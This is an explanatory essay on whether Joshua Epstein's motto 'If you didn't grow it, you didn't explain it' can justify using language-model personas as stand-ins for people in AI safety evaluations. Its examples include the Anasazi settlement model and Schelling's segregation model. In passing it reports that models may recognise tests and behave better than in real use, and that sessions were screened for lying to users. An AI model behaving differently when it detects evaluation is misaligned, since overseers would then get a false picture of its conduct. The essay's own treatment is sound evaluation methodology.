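# Whether Epstein's "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it" can validate language-model personas as stand-ins for people in AI safety evaluations

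## Simulated people in AI safety evaluations and the question about them

A persona simulation is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) instructed or trained to respond as a particular person or kind of person. Researchers and AI companies increasingly use persona simulations in safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system causes or could cause harm. The simulated people talk to the system, rate its answers, or interact with each other as a small society.

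Some conclusions from tests with simulated people are only about the AI system, for example that it will encourage a user to stop taking a medicine. Conclusions about people, for example that a certain share of patients would actually stop, need some reason to believe that simulated people respond as real people do. One candidate is a slogan the social scientist Joshua Epstein coined for computer models of society: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it."

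### Why a safety evaluation may need people

Many safety evaluations involve no users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most of them into capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as help someone break into a computer network, and propensity evaluations, which measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters or deceives. In both, the tester typically sends the model a prompt and grades the response.

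Judging a response without considering who will read it works when the text itself is harmful. A working recipe for a poison is dangerous whoever asked for it. But much harm depends on the reader. Advice on fasting that suits a healthy adult can endanger someone with an eating disorder. According to *Safe for Whom?*, benchmark scores often fail to predict how systems perform in use, because safety there depends on who is using the system and for what purpose.

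It also depends on what that person does next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that the people who do take part in evaluations mostly serve as outside judges, labeling outputs as harmful or harmless. It proposes measuring how much more harm a user could do with the model's help than with conventional tools, which requires a user.

Health advice shows the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, gives scores on HealthBench, a public test that grades a model's answers to health questions against a rubric. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, even when the extra length makes them less useful to the reader. The adjusted scores still don't measure whether a patient skimmed an answer, misread it or threw away a prescription, because the grading uses only the answers.

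Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point out that some behaviour becomes worrying only through repetition, as when a chatbot encourages a user, turn after turn, to depend on it. They also cite a test of 15 leading models on six generation tasks, in which performance fell by about 39% on average when the same instructions arrived over several turns instead of one. That result concerns task performance, not harm to users, but it is a reason to doubt that single replies predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation. Testing a whole conversation requires someone to take the user's part.

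### Why evaluators simulate them

Real people are expensive to recruit and slow to test. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) adds that it is hard to cover the diversity of users' backgrounds and needs, and that privacy, ethics and the risk of harm restrict experiments, especially on vulnerable people. The ethical reason is probably the hardest to get around. Testing a chatbot on people with delusions, to see whether it reinforces them, would risk making the delusions worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which simulates users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, defends simulation partly on the ground that it can test hypotheses that would be unethical or infeasible to test on real users.

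Language models, by contrast, answer almost at once and for little money. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the same appeal in social science, where researchers now use simulated participants in surveys and experiments. Simulation also makes tests repeatable, because a simulated user can bring the same problem to ten chatbots. Logs of real conversations show what users ask, but they do not put each model in a comparable situation, and human testers are hard to standardise.

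Evaluators can also reuse real conversations instead of simulating users. In its report on the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes taking the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and having the new model continue them. When the company replayed an older model on that model's own traffic, the estimated rates of misbehaviour differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. So the method can forecast what a model will do. But it provides little evidence of what the user would write or do after the new reply, because the person in the log was answering the old model.

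### How a persona simulation works

In one case from Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, a learner cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and asks a chatbot to choose. The evaluators want to know whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options or picks one.

They begin with a profile that describes who the learner is, their circumstances, and what they want from the chatbot. Profiles elsewhere range from a few background facts, such as age, gender and education, to an archive of one real person's interviews and past survey answers. Hullman and colleagues call a persona built from such an archive a "digital twin".

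The next part is the instructions to the simulator, the language model that plays the person. For the learner, these include a hidden aim of pressing for a direct recommendation to draw out the failure. They also include "anchors", which are things the simulated learner must do at a given point, such as stressing at turn three that the enrolment deadline is close. The simulator chooses the wording to fit what the chatbot has just written. Weilnhammer and colleagues add general rules that their simulator must speak naturally and never state the goal openly or mention an evaluation.

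Evaluators usually simulate people by prompting a language model, but they can also train a model to do it. Li and colleagues first represent a person as a network of causes, in which anxiety might lead to avoidance, avoidance to isolation, and isolation to more anxiety. They then train a model to talk so that a second model can reconstruct the network from what it says.

The simulator writes a message, the model under test (the AI system whose safety is being evaluated) replies, and the simulator uses the exchange so far to write its next message. The ImpactBench conversations last six turns. Those of Weilnhammer and colleagues last up to ten, ending sooner if the simulator judges that it has already drawn out a failure.

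Finally, an automated judge, usually another language model, scores the transcript against a rubric. For the learner, the judge records only whether the chatbot invited reflection. Weilnhammer and colleagues use scales from 1 to 10 and run each pairing of profile and chatbot three times, because a language model's output varies between runs.

The whole procedure is easy to repeat at scale. ImpactBench tests ten models on 809 behaviours, with three scenarios for each behaviour and a teenage and an adult version of each scenario, for a total of 48,540 conversations. AI companies use similar methods. For example, Anthropic reports running about 4,100 simulated test sessions with its model Claude. Another AI model then reviewed the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user.

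The judge in this procedure scores the chatbot. In the learner's case, it records whether the chatbot invited reflection, but no step records which course anyone takes. An evaluator who wants to know what people would do has to infer that from what the simulator wrote, or ask the simulator.

The simulator is also instructed to look for failures, so the failure rate does not estimate how often real users would encounter them. OpenAI says it built its mental-health tests, which use simulated users, around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise describe their simulated users as approximations, "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". These limits are acceptable in a stress test, but they become a problem when someone reads the result as a frequency.

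### Users, raters and populations

Persona simulations play three roles in evaluations.

A simulated user talks to the model under test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, study simulated airline customers who try to book or change a flight through an AI agent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) limits the simulator's task to imitating how people behave towards chatbots, which may differ from how they behave towards each other.

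A simulated rater judges the model's outputs as a person would. After the airline conversation, the simulator can fill in the survey that a human customer would have received, with questions on how efficient and human-like the agent was and whether the customer would use it again. An automated judge that checks whether a transcript contains a recommendation is a measuring instrument. If the evaluator uses the judge's score to represent what people would think of the conversation, the judge is acting as a simulated rater, and the evaluator needs evidence that people would agree with it.

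A simulated population is a set of personas that interact with each other. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) mentions towns of language-model agents that keep daily routines, gossip and form relationships, as well as platforms that simulate millions of social-media users. A safety researcher might use such a population to see how a false rumour spreads once an AI system starts repeating it.

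### Agent-based models

Simulated societies are much older than language models. An agent-based model is a computer model in which many agents follow rules and interact, so that a researcher can observe patterns in the group. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, which is simple enough to run by hand.

Suppose two kinds of coin are scattered over a chessboard, with some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square where that holds. Each move changes the neighbourhoods the coin leaves and joins, which may cause other coins to move. When the movement stops, the board has usually sorted into large blocks of a single kind, although the rule only requires a third of a coin's neighbours to match. The segregation results from the interaction between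 coins, and someone who read only the rule would be unlikely to predict it.

*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) calls Epstein's slogan the "methodological touchstone" of agent-based modelling. Epstein holds that explaining a pattern requires generating it from agents, but that generating it is not enough to explain it.

### Believability and validity

Believability is how human a simulation seems to whoever judges it, whether a layperson, a clinician or a model. It matters to evaluators because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Anthropic's Petri tool, one model plays the user and audits another. *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a filter that checks each step the auditing model takes and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible. The filter and more concrete scenario instructions together cut the rate at which Claude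 models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%.

It is not obvious what a believable conversation should resemble. *VERA-MH* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots' handling of suicide risk, notes that clinicians may be most familiar with transcripts of talk therapy, but that people usually address chatbots much more directly.

External validity is whether a result from the simulation holds for the real people it is meant to represent. A simulation can be believable without being externally valid, just as an actor can play a patient convincingly without showing how many patients skip their tablets. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* makes the related criticism that researchers typically check whether simulated people stay in role and converse plausibly, whereas a scientific simulation needs them to reach decisions in a faithful way.

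An experiment has internal validity if the difference it finds was caused by the thing the experimenter changed. In ImpactBench, turning an adult scenario into a teenage one also means adapting the circumstances and some of the scripted moves, so if a chatbot treats the two users differently, the cause may be the user's age or the altered conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison captures both. An experimenter could change only the stated age and have good internal validity, but still not know whether real teenagers talk like the simulated ones.

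### The developer's question

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot that answers medical questions, and testing has shown that some of its advice is harmful. The developer wants to know how often people would act on that advice, but has only simulated conversations. In each one, a simulated patient describes a complaint, the chatbot gives bad advice, and the patient replies either that she will follow it or that she would rather ask her doctor first. The developer can count each kind of reply, but wants the count for real patients, who may say one thing to a chatbot and do another at home.

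Suppose the simulation reproduces something already known about people, such as that they follow confident advice more readily than hedged advice. This looks like a successful check, and a researcher might then rely on the simulation in a related setting where there are no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate." They cite work that reproduced human patterns in trust games, in which players decide how much money to give a stranger, and concluded that language models could be used to study human trust more broadly.

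The developer is considering a similar inference, from a known pattern in how people take advice to an unknown rate of harm. If the simulation reproduces the known pattern, does Epstein's standard justify trusting its results about people?

Epstein's slogan means that someone who has not grown a pattern has not explained it. A quick reader can easily take it to mean the converse, that someone who has grown a pattern has explained it, and so be tempted to answer yes. The developer has grown a pattern, and because the agents talk like patients, the explanation feels closer to real people than one built with Schelling's coins.

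## What Epstein's standard requires and what it leaves open

Epstein (1999) wrote in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein (2005) shortened the ending to "explain it" in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*. Growing a pattern means producing it in an agent-based model. Epstein wanted social scientists who claim to explain a norm, a price level or a pattern of settlement to show how individuals could have produced it without central direction.

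### The motto and its converse

Epstein also gives the motto in logical notation:

∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Here x is any large-scale social pattern. A microspecification is the full set of agents, rules and starting conditions from which a model runs. Gx means that some microspecification generates x, and Ex means that we have explained x. The other symbols stand for "for every" (∀), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⊃). The formula means that if no microspecification generates a pattern, we have not explained that pattern.

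In this logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So the motto is false only if we have explained a pattern that no microspecification generates. The converse is Gx ⊃ Ex, "if a microspecification generates it, we have explained it". It is false only if a microspecification generates a pattern that we have not explained.

| The pattern is | Motto (not grown, so not explained) | Converse (grown, so explained) |
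|---|---|---|
| grown and explained | true | true |
| grown but not explained | true | false |
| explained but not grown | false | true |
| neither | true | true |

Anyone who accepts the motto can therefore consistently deny that growing something is enough to explain it, just as someone can believe that winning the lottery requires a ticket and that most tickets lose.

Epstein has repeatedly denied that generating a pattern is enough to explain it. In 1999, he called a microspecification that generates a pattern only a "candidate explanation", and perhaps a weak one. In 2005, he wrote that generative sufficiency, the ability to produce the pattern, is necessary for explanation but not sufficient. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), he again warned readers not to confuse necessity with sufficiency.

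The formula also doesn't specify which microspecification explains the pattern, because Ex refers only to the pattern. Two rival models may both generate a pattern even though only one of them, or neither, is the true explanation. To conclude that a particular model explains the pattern, and not just that the pattern has been explained, we need to know more about the model.

### The right pattern from the wrong process

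Epstein's 1999 example is a picture of a fern. The mathematician Michael Barnsley found a small set of geometric transformations that a computer can apply repeatedly to draw an image that closely resembles a black spleenwort. The computer fills in the tip first, then a few outer branches, eventually a chunk of root, and then returns to the tip, whereas a real fern grows from the bottom up, with each new part connected to the rest. Someone who saw only the finished image could not tell that the process was wrong.

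Epstein's 2005 example uses a model of the Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, that he and several colleagues had built. In the model, simulated households settle an Arizona valley. Suppose, Epstein writes, that the simulated Anasazi reached the true settlement pattern while stumbling around backward and blindfolded. The model would have generated the pattern, but nobody would accept it as an explanation.

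That case is easy because we already know that people don't choose farmland blindfolded. The choice is harder when several microspecifications generate the same pattern and none of them is absurd. Epstein allows for such many-to-one mappings, where we can't tell from the pattern alone which microspecification is right. We then need evidence about individuals, such as psychology experiments that test the rival rules of behaviour, and should prefer the model that fits that evidence better.

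A toy example in the 2005 paper, which Epstein uses for a different purpose, shows why we can learn so little about individuals from a pattern. Three agents share six units of wealth, and the pattern to explain is that one has three units, one has two and one has one. There are six ways to assign those amounts to the three agents. The model succeeds if it produces any of them, so it could match the distribution exactly and still give every agent the wrong amount.

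### What Epstein asks of a model

The motto applies only to how large-scale regularities form. Economists often explain a pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein accepts that this may explain why the pattern persists, but it doesn't explain how people reached it or whether they could have done so in a reasonable time. In one model of economic classes that Epstein helped to build, the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents and the number of past encounters each remembers, and is already immense with 100 agents who each remember ten. In a generative explanation, the agents must produce the pattern on a time scale that matters to humans.

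Without the restriction to emergence, the motto is hard to defend. *ABM fundamentalism*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, points to the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in high-risk technologies. Researchers in this tradition trace failures through the organisations where they happened and compare cases to find causes such as poor supervision and ambiguous communication. It would be odd to deny that this research explains the accidents, even though nobody grew them in a simulation. Epstein could reply that the research does not show how the pattern emerges from individuals, and in 2023 he called part of the motto "purely definitional". That reply saves the motto by reserving the word "explain" for one kind of explanation. The dispute is about whether growing a pattern is necessary to explain it, and neither side thinks that it is sufficient.

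Epstein also requires agents to be cognitively plausible, and has made this requirement stricter over time. At first it meant only bounded rationality, in which agents have limited information and limited ability to calculate. By 2023 Epstein also wanted agents in charged situations, such as panics and pandemics, to have emotions and influence one another. Epstein's own example, Agent_Zero, learns fear by association, estimates danger from how often attacks have recently happened nearby, and is swayed by other agents.

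Epstein concedes that "cognitively plausible" is open to interpretation, but the requirement clearly concerns how an agent arrives at its behaviour. Agent_Zero is a handful of equations that nobody would mistake for a person in conversation. An agent run by a language model may pass for a person in conversation without arriving at its behaviour in a cognitively plausible way.

Not everything in a model has to be grown. A modeller may put in a central bank, for example, and study how households respond to it. If every element had to be grown, so would whatever it grew from, and so on forever. Epstein asks only that modellers not claim to have explained what they put in by hand. So if a modeller writes a tendency to obey authority into the agents, and the agents then obey authority, the modeller has not explained obedience.

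### Explanation, prediction and "as if"

Predicting that something will happen, or when, is different from explaining why it happens, which for Epstein means identifying the mechanism. Either is possible without the other. Suppose a population rises and falls over time and the equation P(t) = A + B sin(Ct) fits the curve perfectly. Epstein grants that the equation is accurate, but it doesn't represent individual people, so it cannot show how their interactions produced the curve.

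This matters most to someone who wants to intervene. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could use population-level equations to estimate how many people had to be vaccinated for herd immunity. But to persuade enough people to get vaccinated, health officials needed to understand why individuals were refusing.

A developer who asks how many patients will follow a chatbot's bad advice wants a prediction, but Epstein's motto is a standard for explanations, not predictions. A prediction needs its own evidence, and a good fit to past data is not enough. If enough curves are drawn at random, some will closely match that data but be useless for predicting the future.

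Epstein rejects the economist Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic agents as an account of explanation. Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can model firms and consumers as optimisers even if they don't solve optimisation problems. They behave "as if" they did, because those who don't are driven out. Epstein's objection is that a falling rock conforms to Newton's equations without solving them. And people often don't even behave as if they were optimising. In an experiment at the RAND Corporation, two researchers played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. They knew when the game would end, so the equilibrium was to defect every time. One cooperated in 68% of the rounds and the other in 78%.

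Epstein's more general objection is that "as if" doesn't identify any particular process. People could also reach an optimum by imitating each other or by wandering at random, so if it is fair to say that they behave as if they were optimising, it is equally fair to say that they behave as if they were doing either of these. The objection seems right about explanation. It is weaker against Friedman's main purpose, which was to defend theories as tools for prediction, because a theory that gets the process wrong can still forecast well as long as conditions stay similar.

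### The Artificial Anasazi

The model behind the blindfold example is the best-known attempt to meet Epstein's standard with real data. It covers Long House Valley, 96 square kilometres of northeastern Arizona, from about 800. Archaeologists have a good record of how many households lived there and where. The population grew, shrank and moved around the valley until about 1300, when everyone left. One old question is whether failing harvests alone can explain why they left.

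In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues place artificial inhabitants in an environment reconstructed from real conditions. Tree rings, pollen and sediments show how wet or dry the valley was, and the team uses this to estimate how much maize each hectare could have yielded each year.

Each agent is a household of five people who eat 160 kg of maize each per year. A household can store up to two years' supply. Each spring it adds what is left in store to the harvest it expects, based on the last one. If the total won't feed it for the coming year, it looks for the closest unused plot that could grow enough food. It then looks for a place to live nearby, preferably on less productive land and close to water. If there is no suitable plot, it leaves the valley. When a daughter marries, she forms a new household, and old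 households die out.

An early version, in which all households had the same lifespan and fertility, reproduced the general shape of the history but had far too many people. Whenever the modellers changed the agents' characteristics to bring the numbers down, the population collapsed too soon. So they let households differ, and searched for the values of eight parameters that brought the simulated population closest to the historical one. In the simplest version of their measure, the error is

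Σₜ |Xₜˢ − Xₜʰ|

where Xₜˢ is the number of simulated households in year t and Xₜʰ the number in the historical record. In other words, they added up the yearly gaps. The best settings reduced the average harvest to about 60% of what the early version had assumed.

The resulting curve follows the record closely, though it is somewhat low for the first two centuries and too high at the peak just after 1100. Simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between the valley's zones, as the real ones did, and drift north over time. The modellers had tuned the parameters to the total population, so I would give the fit to that total little weight. The match in where people lived is better evidence, although its accuracy varied from year to year.

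The model fails to reproduce the final departure from the valley. Its population falls steeply around 1300 but never disappears, because the land could still have fed a smaller number of households in the north. Epstein, who had seen the same failure in the early version, treated it as a finding. Since harvests alone do not generate the departure, they probably do not fully explain it, and something else, perhaps institutional or cultural, helped drive people out. This reasoning uses the motto in the direction that holds, from a failure to grow something to a failure to explain it. Epstein adds that such a model is a scientific instrument because the data can prove it wrong.

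Strictly, though, the failure eliminates only the rules the team tried. The motto's premise is that no microspecification generates the pattern, but a different set of purely environmental rules might have emptied the valley. Axtell and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as hunger combined with epidemic disease, or a population that had become too small to maintain its institutions.

Epstein and his co-authors are less careful about their model's success. They write that to explain a history is to specify agents that generate it, and that by this criterion their model "goes a long way toward explaining this history". Read literally, this is the converse of Epstein's slogan, because it says that growing something is enough to explain it.

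### Different rules, the same history

The model's fit shows little about the households' decisions. Janssen (2009) later rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* and found that its success depends on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households the land can feed. Dropping the agents and assuming that the population always equals the carrying capacity makes the fit only modestly worse, because the maize estimates already account for most of the historical curve.

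Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, kept the agents but replaced the rule that a household moves to the closest available plot. Their program built new rules from factors such as soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours, kept the rules that best fitted the household counts, and recombined them. In fifteen of twenty runs, the best rule had a lower error than the best published result for the original rule.

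| How a household chooses its next plot | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| closest plot (original rule) | 733.6 |
| farthest plot | 728.3 |
| plot in a different zone | 715.5 |
| highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| best soil | 706.3 |

A rule that moves households as far as possible reproduces the history about as well as one that moves them as little as possible. The small differences in the table may not mean much, because the same rule could score quite differently from one search to the next. For example, "Move to a different zone" came out best in four searches, with errors from 715.5 to 753.4.

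Gunaratne and Garibay infer that the real farming households probably cared about good land and about living near others. They ran selected rules 100 times each with slightly varied parameters, and rules based on soil quality, alone or combined with nearness to other households or a change of zone, fitted significantly better than the original. Independent archaeological evidence of organised communities in the region at the time makes the inference more convincing. Without that evidence, it would rest only on the model's fit, and the model also fits fairly well when every simulated household moves to the farthest field.

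### Whether anyone could test the rules

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff argues that the Anasazi model cannot fully explain the valley's history, and that many similar models have the same limitation. Grüne-Yanoff compares it with a simulation of a car crash. Engineers divide the car into a three-dimensional grid, measure the material in each cell, and calculate how the force of the impact travels from cell to cell. The simulation can explain why the windscreen broke where it did, because the engineers have measured the parts and the laws of motion are well confirmed. The Anasazi model needs equally good evidence for its rules of behaviour. The fact that these rules generate the history is hardly evidence for them, since indefinitely many other rules would too.

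Other evidence of how the Anasazi made decisions is hard to find, because nobody can observe them and they left no documents on the subject. The modellers relied on studies of later Pueblo groups and other small farming societies, but such societies differ widely in their attitudes to sharing and cooperation. Experiments on living people would raise the question of whether those people resemble the Anasazi.

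Even if we could solve that problem, experimental results from one situation might not hold in others. The model applies the same rules when a few settlers enter an empty valley, when the valley becomes crowded, when it slowly declines, and when the society collapses, so researchers would have to test the rules in all four situations to support them. But Grüne-Yanoff argues that these experiments would reproduce with real people everything the simulation does, making the simulation unnecessary.

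Grüne-Yanoff thinks calling the model a candidate explanation does not help much. If we have narrowed the possibilities down to two or three, we are close to an explanation, but if there are thousands, we still have nearly all the work to do. Epstein calls having many models that can generate the same phenomenon "an embarrassment of riches", while Grüne-Yanoff considers it a problem.

Defenders of agent-based modelling have replied that this asks too much. Incomplete data and uncertain assumptions about behaviour are problems for all of social science, and if a causal explanation had to include every relevant step, historians and economists would have none either. The defenders prefer to say that we explain something by identifying the entities involved and what they do to bring it about, which together make up a mechanism. Such an explanation can be partial. Schelling's model leaves out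 income, discrimination and much else that segregates real cities, but it identifies one way segregation can come about.

This is a good reply to the demand for completeness, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. A partial explanation still has to be true of the part it covers, and we do not know that Anasazi households moved to the closest plot. Historians face similar difficulties, so they also have reason to be cautious.

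The dilemma about experiments is weaker than it looks, because researchers can know how individuals behave without knowing what a society of them will do. Even if a survey established exactly how many neighbours of their own kind people want, someone would still have to work out what happens when thousands of them move house in response to each other, and a simulation is a good way to do that. The dilemma is a real problem when people's behaviour changes with the society around them. If they become less tolerant as the city becomes more segregated, researchers have to measure tolerance in segregated cities as well, and the more such effects there are, the closer researchers come to having to observe the whole process. How useful a simulation can be therefore depends on how stable people's rules of behaviour are across the situations it covers, which researchers can often check for a few situations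 with reasonable effort.

### What such models can explain

Grüne-Yanoff still sees a role for these models. An early simulation of the atmosphere, built on well-established physics, reproduced wind and pressure patterns for about four weeks and then broke down into chaos. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that kinetic energy stays constant, which is false because friction turns some of it into heat. The altered model could not explain the climate's causes, but it showed that the original lacked something to dampen instabilities. Grüne-Yanoff calls this a potential functional explanation because it identifies a function that some part of the real system must perform, without identifying the part. The Anasazi model does not provide even this, because its makers never added the component that would drive the last households out.

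Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, are more optimistic, but they think that generating a pattern proves only that a set of assumptions can produce it. To explain anything, the modeller has to vary the assumptions systematically and see how the result changes. Marchionni and Ylikoski quote a revised slogan from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it."

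Their example of a model that stops too early is a simulation of the Marseille fish market, where the same buyers and sellers meet every day, yet prices continue to differ and buyers remain loyal to particular sellers. The simulated traders learn from experience, and the modellers showed that this kind of learning can produce both patterns. But they varied only how much the buyers differ from each other, so they left it largely open which of their assumptions were responsible.

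Modellers vary the assumptions for two reasons. One is to find out what the result depends on, for instance by raising and lowering the share of similar neighbours below which a coin in Schelling's model is moved. The other is to check that the result doesn't depend on an unrealistic assumption made for convenience. If segregation still appears when the edges of the chessboard are joined up, the edges did not cause it. Once modellers know what the result depends on, they can say what would happen in the model if something were different. Whether this would also happen in the world depends on whether the assumptions behind the result are realistic, which Marchionni and Ylikoski say is an empirical question.

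By this standard, later work on the Anasazi model explained much of what the original did not. Janssen varied the food supply and the agents' behaviour, and found that the food supply accounts for most of the model's fit. Gunaratne and Garibay varied the rule for choosing a plot, and found that opposite rules can fit about equally well. The model therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that harvests shaped the rise and fall of the valley's population, and some support to the claim that harvests were not the only reason people left. It gives very little support to any claim about how a household decided where to farm. Archaeologists need evidence about households to support a claim of that kind.

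## Whether the standard applies to language-model personas

Epstein's standard applies to the Anasazi model, but it is less clear that it applies to the developer's simulated patients. Epstein uses the motto for "macroscopic social regularities" that arise among individuals who differ from each other, interact locally and act without central direction. Whether a persona simulation meets these conditions depends mostly on its role.

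### Populations, raters and users

Epstein's standard applies to a simulated population when interactions among its personas produce a group-level pattern. For example, a thousand personas might pass on a rumour that takes hold in some groups of friends and dies out in others.

Some simulated populations contain only one agent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations that use language models, describes studies of herd behaviour in which the researcher tells a single agent that ten others chose option A, though no others exist, and then asks it to choose. Such a study may show how a model responds to a majority, but it does not show how a majority forms.

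A single simulated rater reads an answer and gives a score, which doesn't grow anything in Epstein's sense. A thousand raters produce a distribution of scores, but if none of them sees another's score, the distribution is just a tally, like the result of a survey. Epstein's motto therefore gives no reason to trust or distrust simulated raters. Their validity depends on whether their scores match people's.

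A simulated user talking to one chatbot is a borderline case. Suppose the user mentions a vague suspicion about the neighbours. The chatbot responds as if it were well founded, the user expresses more certainty, and after ten turns both are describing a conspiracy as fact. Nobody scripted this escalation, and someone who had read only the user's profile might not have predicted it. It results from the interaction, as segregation does in Schelling's model, so the simulation seems to have grown it in Epstein's sense.

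On the other hand, two parties are not a society, and running their conversation ten thousand times produces ten thousand unconnected conversations, which is again a tally. Evaluators also often direct the simulated user's behavior, as ImpactBench does with its undecided learner. The chatbot does not stand in for anything, because it is the system the developer wants to test.

The case against applying Epstein's standard to personas is stronger when evaluators report a failure rate across many separate conversations, as they usually do, though there is some case for applying it when they study how a single conversation escalates. Whether it applies doesn't matter much, because even a simulation that the standard clearly applies to is only a candidate explanation of the pattern it grows.

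### What changes when a language model replaces a written rule

Anyone can read in Schelling's model that a coin, which represents a resident, moves if fewer than a third of its neighbours match it. If a language model plays the resident, the researcher writes a description of a person, and billions of numbers set during training determine what that person does, so nobody can look up the threshold for moving.

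Epstein argued in 2005 that every agent-based model is equivalent to a set of mathematical functions, and that each run is a strict deduction from its starting conditions. Even the randomness comes from a deterministic procedure in the computer. Formally, this is also true of a simulation run by a language model. But Epstein preferred agent-based models to the equivalent equations because people can immediately recognise them as models of social interaction. Much of this advantage is lost with a language model, because the process that produces its readable transcripts is hard to understand.

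The researcher can also force the result. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) points out that adjusting the prompts can make agents produce almost any target pattern. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a fake-news study that instructed its agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". If those agents cling to their beliefs, they may only be following instructions. The audit found that 50.6% of prompts contained constraints that determined the outcome in advance, and that only about 6% of studies of persuasion and debate avoided such constraints.

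Whether an instruction is a fault depends on the research question. A researcher who tells most agents to be selfish can't use them to find out whether people share, but can use them to study how selfish people behave. Similarly, a simulated patient whose profile says she trusts chatbots provides no evidence of how much real patients trust them, but researchers can still use the persona to test how a chatbot responds to a trusting patient.

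The agent also arrives at its behaviour differently. A language model repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researcher adds the interpretation that the output is "what a 58-year-old with diabetes would do". Zhao and colleagues take this distinction between computation and interpretation from the philosopher Frances Egan, who argues that such an interpretation needs its own justification. They also quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers correctly although most people do not multiply that way.

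The best reply is that language models are trained on text written by people, and to predict that text well, a model may have to learn real regularities in how people react, including some that no social scientist has written down as a rule. An explanation also doesn't have to be accurate at every level. Predicting tokens doesn't have to resemble thinking, just as the equations of Epstein's Agent_Zero don't resemble neurons. But the simulated patient does have to become more or less willing to follow advice for the same reasons as a real patient.

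Zhao and colleagues treat this as an assumption to be tested separately in each domain, which seems right. A model may have learned from millions of examples how people complain to customer service, but learned much less about what patients do with their pills after they log off, because few patients write about it.

One broad test was not encouraging. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, put ten models through 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics, using the original materials, sample sizes and statistical tests. They first estimated the probability that an effect exists, given the human data (πₕ) and given the simulated data (πₐ). In its simplest form, their score is the probability that both sets of data support the same conclusion:

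πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

The human effects in these experiments are well established, so πₕ is close to 1 and the score is close to πₐ. The average score was 0.397, with a higher score for social psychology (0.464) than for strategic games (0.343). The domain therefore matters, but neither figure is good. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. The best current models might do better, although larger models in the test did not score consistently higher.

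### Recalling a pattern and generating it

Schelling's coins had not read Schelling. A language model probably has, so it may produce segregation because it knows how the story ends.

Researchers have argued about whether the standard applies to language-model agents playing the naming game. In this game, randomly paired agents each choose a word or letter. They gain 100 points if their choices match, lose 50 if they don't, and then meet new partners. In a 2025 study, populations of language-model agents eventually settled on one choice, although no agent could see the whole population. The study called this the spontaneous emergence of a convention.

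Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that a player should repeat a successful move. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that one cannot tell from the results whether the agents formed a convention or reproduced what they had read about conventions.

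*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) gives the original researchers' response. When asked, every model answered that it was playing against a single opponent. A player with one opponent should stick to the first word that works. But if all the agents did this, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. A small group that kept using another word could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if agents only repeat what has worked. And because the words are interchangeable, knowledge of the game isn't enough to predict which one will win.

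This makes it hard to believe that the agents were just reproducing a known outcome. However, it supports a claim about language models, not people. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest that some of the behaviour is specific to language models, such as a population's preference for one word that its members do not show individually. They also concede that recall may spoil other experiments. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models reported basing their choices on published research.

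The problem is common and may be growing. Given the instructions from the simulations in the PIMMUR audit, six recent models correctly identified what was being studied in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot.

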